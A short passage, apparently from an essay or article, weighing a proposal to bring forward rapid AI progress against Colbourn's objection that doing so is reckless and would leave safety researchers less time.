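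Their own proposal to bring forward the start of very rapid AI progress has the same difficulty. They suggest that starting earlier could spread the progress over a longer period, because better algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later. Institutions would then have longer to adjust. Colbourn called this "a terrible and reckless idea", because nobody knows exactly when AI will begin to improve itself. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic has since strengthened his objection. Speeding up progress now would leave safety researchers less time, and the gain for institutions is much less certain.
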